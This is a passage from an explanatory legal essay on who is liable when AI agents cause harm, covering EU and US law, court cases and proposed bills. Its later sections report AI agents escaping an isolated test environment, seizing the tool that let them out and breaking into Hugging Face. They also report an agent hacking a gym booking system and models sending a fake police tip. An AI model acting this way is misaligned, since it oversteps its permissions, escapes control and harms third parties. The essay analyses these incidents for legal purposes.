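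A deployer also becomes a manufacturer if it presents the agent as its own product under its own name, or if it develops an agent for its own use. The same applies if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the result or puts it into service. Where product safety rules do not define a substantial modification, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

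Connecting a records agent to the parcel company's database would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the vendor sold the agent for that purpose. Reworking the agent so that it approves refunds and moves money might well count. If it did, the parcel company could avoid liability only by proving that the harm came from a part of the agent its changes had not affected, and the parts of a language model are not easy to separate.

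The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an open-source model is not liable under the directive, but a builder that puts the model into a commercial agent is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the agent. The exemption does not cover software that a company supplies for a price, or in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

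Companies that publish powerful models for free are harder to classify. They may be trying to attract customers for their paid services, and the recitals treat a free product as commercial if a company supplies it in the course of business. Many publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but not the code and data needed to reproduce it. The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code, so a court would first have to decide whether such a model counts as open source.

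No contract can exclude or limit this liability to an injured person, and no member state may cap it. A vendor's "as is" clause therefore has no effect against someone the directive protects. The companies can still divide the cost among themselves by contract, without affecting the injured person's claim. For example, a manufacturer that uses a small software firm's component can agree not to recover from the firm what it pays in compensation.

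### Why the client gets nothing from the directive

The directive does not help the client in the example, for three reasons, any one of which would defeat the claim. It compensates only natural persons (human beings), and the client is a company. It covers lost data only if nobody uses the data for professional purposes, and the client lost business records. It also excludes pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to something the directive protects.

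A sole trader would also lose. She is a person, but her customer list is professional data, and the rule for data is stricter than for other property. If an agent controlling her heating caused a fire, she could claim for a laptop she used both for work and at home, but not for a file she used for both. Legislators excluded such files because they feared too many lawsuits.

The directive would help someone whose agent erased their family photographs, unless they could restore the pictures from a backup for free, in which case they would have no material loss. It would also help someone who suffered physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm because of a defective agent. But even if the events had happened in Europe under the new rules, the directive would not have helped PocketOS or its rental firms, which are businesses, or Jake Moffatt, who lost only money.

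The client can still sue for breach of contract or negligence, since the directive doesn't affect either claim. Member states may also be free to extend strict product liability to property used for work. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that they could do so under the 1985 directive, in a case about a generator that caught fire in a Lyon hospital. That reasoning probably still holds, because the new directive doesn't cover damage to business property either, but a country would have to extend liability in its own law.

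### The AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also divides responsibility between companies, but it imposes duties before anything goes wrong and leaves compensation to other laws. Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The vendor would be the provider of the records agent, and the parcel company would be its deployer.

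The provider of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to supervise it. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties. Companies that train general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as telling builders what they need to know about a model's abilities and limits.

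An amending regulation has given companies more time to meet the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of those duties were due to begin, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products until 2 August 2028, as Danish Standards reported in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was meant to allow time to prepare the necessary standards and support measures, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also prohibited new uses and widened the enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office. The new prohibitions applied from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*,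 a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The postponement makes little difference to the parcel company. Stand-alone systems count as high-risk mainly because of the area they serve, such as recruitment, education, credit or law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore usually high-risk, even if it can't change any files. The power to erase a business's records doesn't by itself put an agent in that category. Such an agent would more likely fall under the rule that people must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system. AKOS notes that the amendment did not postpone this rule.

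The Act gives the client no right to damages. A breach can still help a claimant, because judges consider mandatory safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, and some national courts may treat the breach as evidence of negligence.

In September 2022, alongside the new product liability rules, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that businesses could have used. It covered companies as well as individuals, and any type of damage that national law recognised. It would have kept each country's requirement of fault, so the client would still have had to prove that the vendor was careless. But courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because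 it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

### Do American courts treat AI as a product?

The United States has no federal product liability statute for AI, so state law applies. Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical goods and not to services or ideas. The best-known attempt to apply strict liability to a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

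Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and failure to warn. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

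Conway allowed most of the case to continue in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for her complaints about the ideas it expressed. The alleged design faults included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and chatbots programmed to imitate human mannerisms. Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may have caused the harm, but reasoned that, on Garcia's account, the app's design had made them possible. She relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which a court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after someone claimed that it had distracted a driver. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

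This reasoning fits a records agent better than a chatbot. The client objects to the software's design, which let it erase a file without approval, and not to any idea the agent expressed.

Conway's ruling on Google is more relevant to model providers. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Conway wrote that Google would not be a component maker if the founders had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Conway let the claim continue because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed technology to the app, and that it had provided computing power without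 which the app would not have existed.

A company that sells access to its model supplies an actual component, so a claimant would find that point easier to prove than Garcia did against Google. The claimant would still have to show that the model was defective or that its provider had taken a substantial part in the integration. Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with a case about car seats, in which designing the seats together with the carmaker had not been enough. A provider that offers every customer the same access and manual would have a good argument that it took no part in designing the records agent. That argument would be much weaker if the provider had sent its own engineers to help the vendor build the agent.

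A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the allegations are true, so Conway's ruling did not establish whether Garcia's were. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Because of the settlement, no jury heard Garcia's case and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

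Lawyers differ over how much weight Conway's ruling carries. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, presents it as confirmation that American courts are extending a design-based approach from social media to AI. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman warned that early wins of this kind may give claimants "false hope". Both can be right, because the ruling gives other judges a workable way to separate design from ideas but does not bind them.

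### The economic loss rule

Garcia had lost a son, but the client's $2 million loss is purely financial. Under the economic loss rule, American courts often refuse to award damages for this kind of loss in negligence or product liability cases.

The US Supreme Court gave the classic reasons in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Turbines in several oil tankers had failed and damaged only themselves. The companies that had chartered the ships sued the turbine manufacturer for repair costs and lost income. The Court ruled against them because a buyer whose product damages only itself has received less value than it paid for, and commercial buyers can protect themselves against that with a warranty. The case fell under maritime law, but most states follow a similar rule. If the records agent merely stopped working, the parcel company would have to rely on its contract with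 the vendor.

The client, by contrast, bought nothing from the vendor, and the agent destroyed the client's records. The rule generally doesn't cover damage to property other than the product itself, so the client could sue if its records count as property.

Courts have not settled whether losing data counts as physical damage. Some of the closest cases are about insurance policies. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona held that a computer distributor had suffered physical damage when a power failure wiped settings from its machines. Three years later, a California appeals court held that an insurance agency that had lost a database had not suffered a "direct physical loss". Both courts were interpreting policy wording, so neither case decides what the client could recover from the vendor, but together they show that judges can describe the same kind of harm very differently.

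If the records are not property, the client faces a second version of the rule, which limits negligence claims by strangers for lost money. California's Supreme Court applied it in 2019 to businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents away. The judges worried that there would be no sensible place to cut off liability, since almost every business in the area had lost something.

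The client has a fairly good answer to that worry, because it is a single victim and the vendor knew its agent would handle the records of the parcel company's clients. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let an airport restaurant sue a building contractor whose late work had hurt its business, even though the contractor's agreement was with the landlord. The work plainly affected the restaurant, and the loss was easy to foresee. Similarly, the vendor's contract is with the parcel company, but its work affects the client. Not every state recognises such an exception, so the outcome could depend on where the client sues.

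### *Mobley v. Workday* and liability under discrimination law

Some claimants can avoid these difficulties because a statute gives them a right to sue over lost opportunities. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software, and every employer rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. American employment discrimination laws apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer.

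In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, the law firm Seyfarth reported. An applicant could therefore sue the vendor directly, even though the employers had made the hiring decisions. Lin wrote, in a passage quoted in Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. She, too, had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true.

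Workday can reply that an agent must be under its principal's control, and that employers cannot see how its software reaches a decision. Chang answers that employers keep the right to control the software, since they can override a rejection, change the settings or end the contract. He compares them to clients who hire a professional whose judgment they cannot direct. He would not extend the same liability to a company that only provides a database and does not score candidates. That line seems sensible, though some products will fall close to it, such as software that sorts applications without recommending anyone.

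In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age claims together. By Chang's account, the case involves about 1.1 billion processed applications. On 22 June 2026 Lin rejected most of Workday's objections to a new set of claims, according to Fellows (2026) in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*. The new claims included the theory that the software disadvantages disabled people by treating gaps in employment as a bad sign. In July Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal, and the parties were still exchanging evidence, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday is liable.

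Mobley's theory would not help the client much. No statute gives the owner of deleted records a right to sue "any agent" of the company that held them. Under general agency law, an agent is liable for its own wrongs, so even if the vendor were the parcel company's legal agent, the client would have to prove that the vendor had done something wrong itself. The client would again have to argue negligence and get past the economic loss rule. But if Lin's reasoning holds, a builder whose product makes decisions about people cannot escape liability by saying that its customer had the final word.

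### How would the AI LEAD Act divide liability?

The *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal product liability law for AI in the United States. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. Two more senators joined them in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but the bill was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page.

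The bill would place most of the liability on developers, meaning anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A claimant could sue over a careless design, an inadequate warning or a broken promise about the product. A developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken every possible care and had no contract with the claimant. To prove a careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. This would be easy in the example, because the safeguard costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

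A deployer would be liable as if it were a developer if it substantially modified the product in a way the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the product. Using the product as the developer intended counts as neither. If the developer is before the court and can pay, the judge must release a deployer that did not modify or misuse the product in these ways. But if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place, and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

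Under these rules, the parcel company would leave the lawsuit early because it used the records agent for its intended purpose, and the vendor would remain. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the parcel company could owe everything the vendor would have owed, and its right to recover that money from the vendor would be worth little. The bill would thus give deployers a reason to check their suppliers' finances.

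The bill defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, so a claimant under it would have a strong argument against applying the economic loss rule. The bill would also stop a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, though judges would have to decide which limits are unreasonable.

Even so, the client might be unable to use it. The headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and the definition of a claimant covers any person, including a corporation. But the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, classes of individuals, their legal representatives and attorneys general, so a court could well conclude that a company cannot bring a claim. If the sponsors want businesses to have the right, they could fix this by adding one word.

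Another objection is that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment even if the harm came earlier, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* points out. A company could therefore be strictly liable for a product it sold before the rule existed. The bill's very broad definition of an AI system also includes software that helps someone make a decision using any "algorithmic or computational methods", which could describe an ordinary spreadsheet program. Developers of such software could face strict liability for financial losses that their contracts have always excluded.

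The bill is also surprisingly lenient toward careless deployers. If the parcel company had given the agent needlessly broad access and kept no backups, it could still leave the federal case, because it would have neither modified the agent nor intentionally misused it. The client could probably still sue it for negligence under state law, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict. But the company might argue that such a suit conflicts with its right to leave the federal case.

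The American bill also doesn't provide a way to divide the loss between the model provider and the vendor, who would both be developers, one of the model and the other of the agent. The EU directive has a rule for a component that was sound until someone built it into a badly designed product. Under the American bill, a judge would have to decide without such a rule whether the model was defective or the vendor had given it too much power.

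## Who pays when an agent does harm that nobody asked for?

The parcel company's agent went wrong while doing a job, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face had not asked them for anything. The agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July as an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A person who did the same could face prosecution under a forty-year-old federal law. But liability under that law depends on what the intruder intended, and a company may be able to say truthfully that its staff did not intend a break-in.

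### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

*Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the first lawsuit over the break-in. The complaint takes much of its account from OpenAI's own technical report and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It says OpenAI was testing an internal model's hacking ability without the filters meant to stop its models from attempting risky cyber work. By 26 May, agents had found a way from the test environment to the internet. On 26 June they took control of the internal tool that had let them out. OpenAI took that tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. On 10 and 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained confidential information, including login details for its live systems. The complaint says about 700 agents took part.

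These dates matter more to a court than the agents' methods. The first escape may have surprised everyone, but the July break-in is much harder to call unforeseeable, because OpenAI had just shut down a compromised tool and started again two days later. Shutting down the tool doesn't prove that OpenAI knew how far the agents had got, and whether it knew will have to be established in the lawsuits.

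The complaint also cites METR's finding that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". This reasoning helps a claimant prove OpenAI's knowledge only if an employee read it at the time or a monitoring system alerted an employee to it.

State officials reacted quickly. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

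### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime statute, which prohibits knowingly accessing someone else's computer system without permission, or causing such access. Only the owner or lessee of the system or data can sue under that statute, so LASST relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets others sue over an unlawful business practice if it has cost them money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the break-in. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023),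 California's Supreme Court accepted that staff time can count as such a loss, provided the organisation did not spend it on the lawsuit. OpenAI can still dispute whether a few briefings amount to a real loss.

The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem. LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously, but blocking that defense does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST's complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were "running amok without proper safeguards". Even if that is true, a judge would have to decide whether knowing that agents are misbehaving in a test amounts to knowingly causing them to enter another company's servers.

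LASST wants court orders rather than damages. One of them would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access any computer without authorization, directly or through its agents. If a judge used that wording, the same dispute would return after the next break-in, because OpenAI would have violated the order only if it had known what the agents were doing.

Hugging Face could sue more easily, since the agents broke into its own systems. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons". Hugging Face hosts models from many AI companies, including OpenAI, so suing one of them could be awkward. OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

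### California's lawsuit

California sued in the same court on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without showing that he or the state lost anything. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details. Bonta says the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". This is close to arguing that OpenAI was careless, which largely avoids the question of whether anyone intended the break-in.

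Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety, and this could be the more expensive claim. He seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the total would be $1.75 million, a small sum for OpenAI. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, after the trial judge had counted misleading communications about medical implants one by one. A company that makes the same promise to millions of customers could therefore face penalties for a very large number of violations.

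The other claim is public nuisance, an old remedy for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of the public. In 2017 a California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's emphasis on what OpenAI knew fits that precedent. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious, and in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to an opioid manufacturer. Bonta will also have to show that the tests endangered the public at large, although the best-documented victim is one company.

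He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them and restore money that people and organisations lost. Under the Unfair Competition Law, restoration normally means returning money that the defendant took from the victim. Whatever Hugging Face spent on investigation and repairs did not go to OpenAI, so even a complete victory for California might not cover those costs.

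OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI may be right that it is being treated unfairly, but the argument is legally risky because a danger that every major lab has identified is plainly foreseeable.

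Neither lawsuit had produced a reported ruling by early December 2026.

### The Australian fitness class

In a lower-stakes Australian case that Axios described, an agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a full fitness class in place of another customer. Nothing suggests that the user wanted the agent to hack anything. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised, so he probably committed no crime unless he saw what the agent planned and let it continue.

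The customer who lost the place could claim that the man, or the company that built the agent, was careless, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover the price of one class. Cancelling the booking would be a better remedy than a lawsuit, but the gym would first have to find out what happened. If agents did this often, the losses could fall on thousands of people, each of whom lost too little to sue, and a regulator or a class action would have to deal with them.

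### Why hacking law may not apply

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offences require intentional access to a computer without authorization, or intentional damage to one. Victims can also sue for compensation under the Act, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, but they have to prove the same intent. A civil claim by Hugging Face would therefore face much the same difficulty as a prosecution.

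A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' intentions to it. If an engineer uses an agent as a tool to break into a competitor's server, the engineer has the necessary intent, and the company may be guilty as well. But if the agent breaks in without being told to, there may be no human intention to attribute to the company.

OpenAI's case is a little more complicated because its staff did want the agents to hack, though only inside the test. In criminal law, someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder, because the law transfers the intent from the intended victim to the actual one. But that doctrine requires an unlawful intent, and OpenAI was free to attack its own test systems. A closer comparison is a shooting range. The owner intends people to fire guns there, but if a bullet escapes and hits a neighbour, the owner has not intentionally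 shot anyone, though they may well have been careless about the wall that should have stopped it.

Carelessness is enough for a negligence claim but not for a conviction under the Act, so the warnings before July help a negligence claimant much more than a prosecutor. Each further escape makes it harder for a company to say it did not expect the next one, but a company can expect an accident without necessarily intending it.

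### Can there be harm with nobody liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). As a possible example, the article mentions Anthropic's disclosure that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. Knowingly giving the police false information can be a crime, but if no one at the company knew about the tip, nobody had the knowledge the crime requires.

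Weil is right about a particular case only if no human intended the harm and the victim can't successfully sue any company for carelessness. According to LASST, OpenAI left out its usual filters, found a compromised tool and went back to testing two days later. A court could easily call that careless, so the case that set off the debate may be a poor example of the liability gap. If Hugging Face's losses were purely financial, it might find it harder to get past the economic loss rule than to prove carelessness.

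The parcel company's agent can delete a client's records even with the safeguard in place. If 1,000 such companies each had a 0.5% chance of this in a year, there would be five deletions a year on average, and the clients would lose $10 million even though every company had been careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

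Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both make AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He called the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. Ryan Calo similarly told Axios that negligence liability can push companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security, even if courts refuse to impose strict liability.

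Ohm disagrees with Weil less than it first appears. He also said that having to prove intent could limit hacking laws, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. He evidently thinks existing law can do a good deal, but not enough.

How well negligence can adapt probably depends on where the agent works. A laboratory that tests hacking ability can cut the test system off from the internet. Judges could come to treat almost any escape as proof that the lab had not done this properly, which would be close to strict liability without a new statute. But a coding or booking agent needs the internet to do its job. Its builder can restrict what it does there, but no single precaution would prevent every harmful action and still leave the agent useful.

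### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover the companies and people behind an agent. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government.

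Just before the announcement, Roll Call described the test for developers in Hawley's plans as "reckless design". A reckless company knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway, whereas a company can fail to provide reasonable safeguards through inattention. A reasonableness test would therefore come close to punishing negligence as a crime, which American law seldom does for serious offences. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. It would be fairer to require recklessness for criminal charges and use the lower standard only for compensation.

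If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI would have been both operator and developer. It was testing whether the model could hack, so it could hardly have denied knowing that the model might be able to. The dispute would have been about its safeguards. The Australian would probably escape liability under the test for operators because he did not know what the agent would do, but the agent's developer might still be liable.

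The bill would do little for the parcel company's client. The records agent had permission to use the system it deleted the files from, so the deletion was probably not hacking.

### Two strict liability proposals

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

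A law of this kind could help the parcel company's client considerably, because the client would no longer have to prove that the vendor or the model provider had been careless. But the final text would have to treat lost business records as harm and specify whether "developer" means the vendor, the model provider or both. The EU's product liability directive imposes strict liability for software, but its definitions still leave the client without compensation.

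The third proposal is much narrower. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a model bill for legislatures to adopt. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that the bill would apply only to catastrophes. These include the death of at least 100 people, serious injury to at least 500, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm could come from a single event or build up over any 12-month period. The client's loss is one five-hundredth of the $1 billion threshold, and it would count as property damage only if courts treated the records as property.

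The bill would place liability on companies that train or control the most powerful general-purpose models, defined partly by whether training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Victims would not have to prove a defect or a lack of care. If several developers were involved, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that published its model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years if other people's versions caused foreseeable catastrophes.

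The bill would exempt deployers, users, and builders that only integrate a model from this liability, though a victim could still sue them for negligence. It would also void contracts that force them to indemnify the developer. If it had applied to the running example, the model provider could not have passed its liability on to the vendor.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the bill's computing threshold could miss models that are as dangerous as those it covers. The bill also treats developing a covered model as ultra-hazardous only after a catastrophe has happened, which is odd because courts normally decide whether an activity is ultra-hazardous by considering the activity itself. Still, the Institute's approach has the practical advantage of leaving everyday accidents to ordinary law and not requiring anyone to declare all AI development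 ultra-hazardous.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Strict liability does not automatically make companies more careful, because its effect depends on the client being able to prove its case and the company being able to pay. The figures in the running example assume both.

| Expected cost per year | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| To the parcel company, without the safeguard | $40,000 | $40,000 |
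| To the parcel company, with the safeguard | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| To the client, with the safeguard | $10,000 | $0 |

Under either rule, the company saves money by installing the safeguard. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the general version of this result in 1980. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $10,000. There is a good argument that the company should, because it chose to use the agent and profits from it, while the client may not know the agent exists.

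Shavell also showed that how much of a risky activity people undertake can depend on the liability rule. Suppose the agent saves the parcel company $85,000 a year in wages. After paying the vendor $60,000 and spending $20,000 on the safeguard, the company is $5,000 better off. But the client now has an expected loss of $10,000, so together they are $5,000 worse off than if the company had kept its clerks. The company would still use the agent under negligence, because it would not have to pay for the client's loss, but under strict liability it would have to pay and so would keep the clerks.

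Another argument for strict liability is that courts don't yet know what careful AI development looks like, because norms for reasonable AI safety are, as Axios notes, still emerging. To prove negligence, a claimant normally has to name a precaution the company should have taken. A lab that could discover a safer way to train its models has little reason under negligence to spend money looking for one, since no judge would blame it for failing to use a method that nobody has invented. Under strict liability, the lab saves money whenever an invention prevents harm.

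The main argument for a negligence rule is that companies receive only part of the benefit of their products. An agent that finds flaws in widely used software makes many people's computers safer, but only the maker's customers pay for it. If the maker had to pay for all the harm but received only some of the benefit, it might abandon a product worth having. This may be part of why Calo expects courts to resist strict liability if they see AI as socially useful.

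Existing American doctrine also supports his prediction. Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. These activities are uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. A records agent puts data at risk rather than people's bodies, and businesses everywhere use AI agents. Testing a model's hacking ability without its usual filters comes closer to meeting this test because very few companies do it, but the harm at Hugging Face was not physical.

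Negligence also takes better account of shared control. Several companies contributed to the PocketOS deletion, and making the model provider strictly liable for the whole loss would have given the others less reason to fix their parts. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. A strict liability law can account for shared control by reducing damages for a careless victim and letting the companies recover from one another, but a court would then have to examine everyone's conduct, as it would under negligence.

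The traditional common-law rule for dog bites suggests a compromise between strict liability and negligence. An owner is strictly liable for a bite if the owner knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. By analogy, a lab whose agents had already escaped from one test would have to pay for any harm from the next escape, however careful it had been, while a developer with no such warning would be liable only for negligence. A lab could try to avoid the stricter rule by monitoring its agents less, so the law would have to count what the lab should have discovered as well as what it knew.

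Strict liability is easiest to justify when an agent harms a stranger, such as Hugging Face. The parcel company's client could agree to a higher price in return for the company's promise to pay for any deletion. Hugging Face could not negotiate with OpenAI over a test it did not know about, or reduce the risk by changing how OpenAI ran the test. Strict liability is harder to justify for an ordinary business agent whose risks depend on decisions by several companies, especially when those affected could have dealt with the risk by contract.

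### The White House's preference for existing law

The Trump administration wants to rely on the threat of lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws work better. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

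Bessent's words, taken literally, describe strict liability, which goes further than existing American law generally does. If he meant that, Trahan's draft would serve his purpose better than the current rules. He may have meant only that companies should remain open to lawsuits, in which case victims would usually bear the losses that occur despite reasonable care.

One sensible argument for waiting to legislate is that judges can respond to what agents do, while a statute might fix definitions that soon become obsolete. The Institute's computing threshold carries that risk. But cases take years, and companies can settle before a court makes any rule, as Google and Character.AI did in *Garcia*. Liability also depends on victims learning who harmed them. At the September hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego complained that companies had no general duty to report rogue models.

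The Trump administration has already gone somewhat beyond existing liability law. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Neither step gives victims a new right to compensation.

Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This duty would put the idea behind negligence into federal law, but it would not help someone harmed by a company that had been careful. The draft would also override state AI laws. If those included AB 316, future claimants in California could lose the law that LASST is using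 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents.

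## How is it proved whose failure caused the loss?

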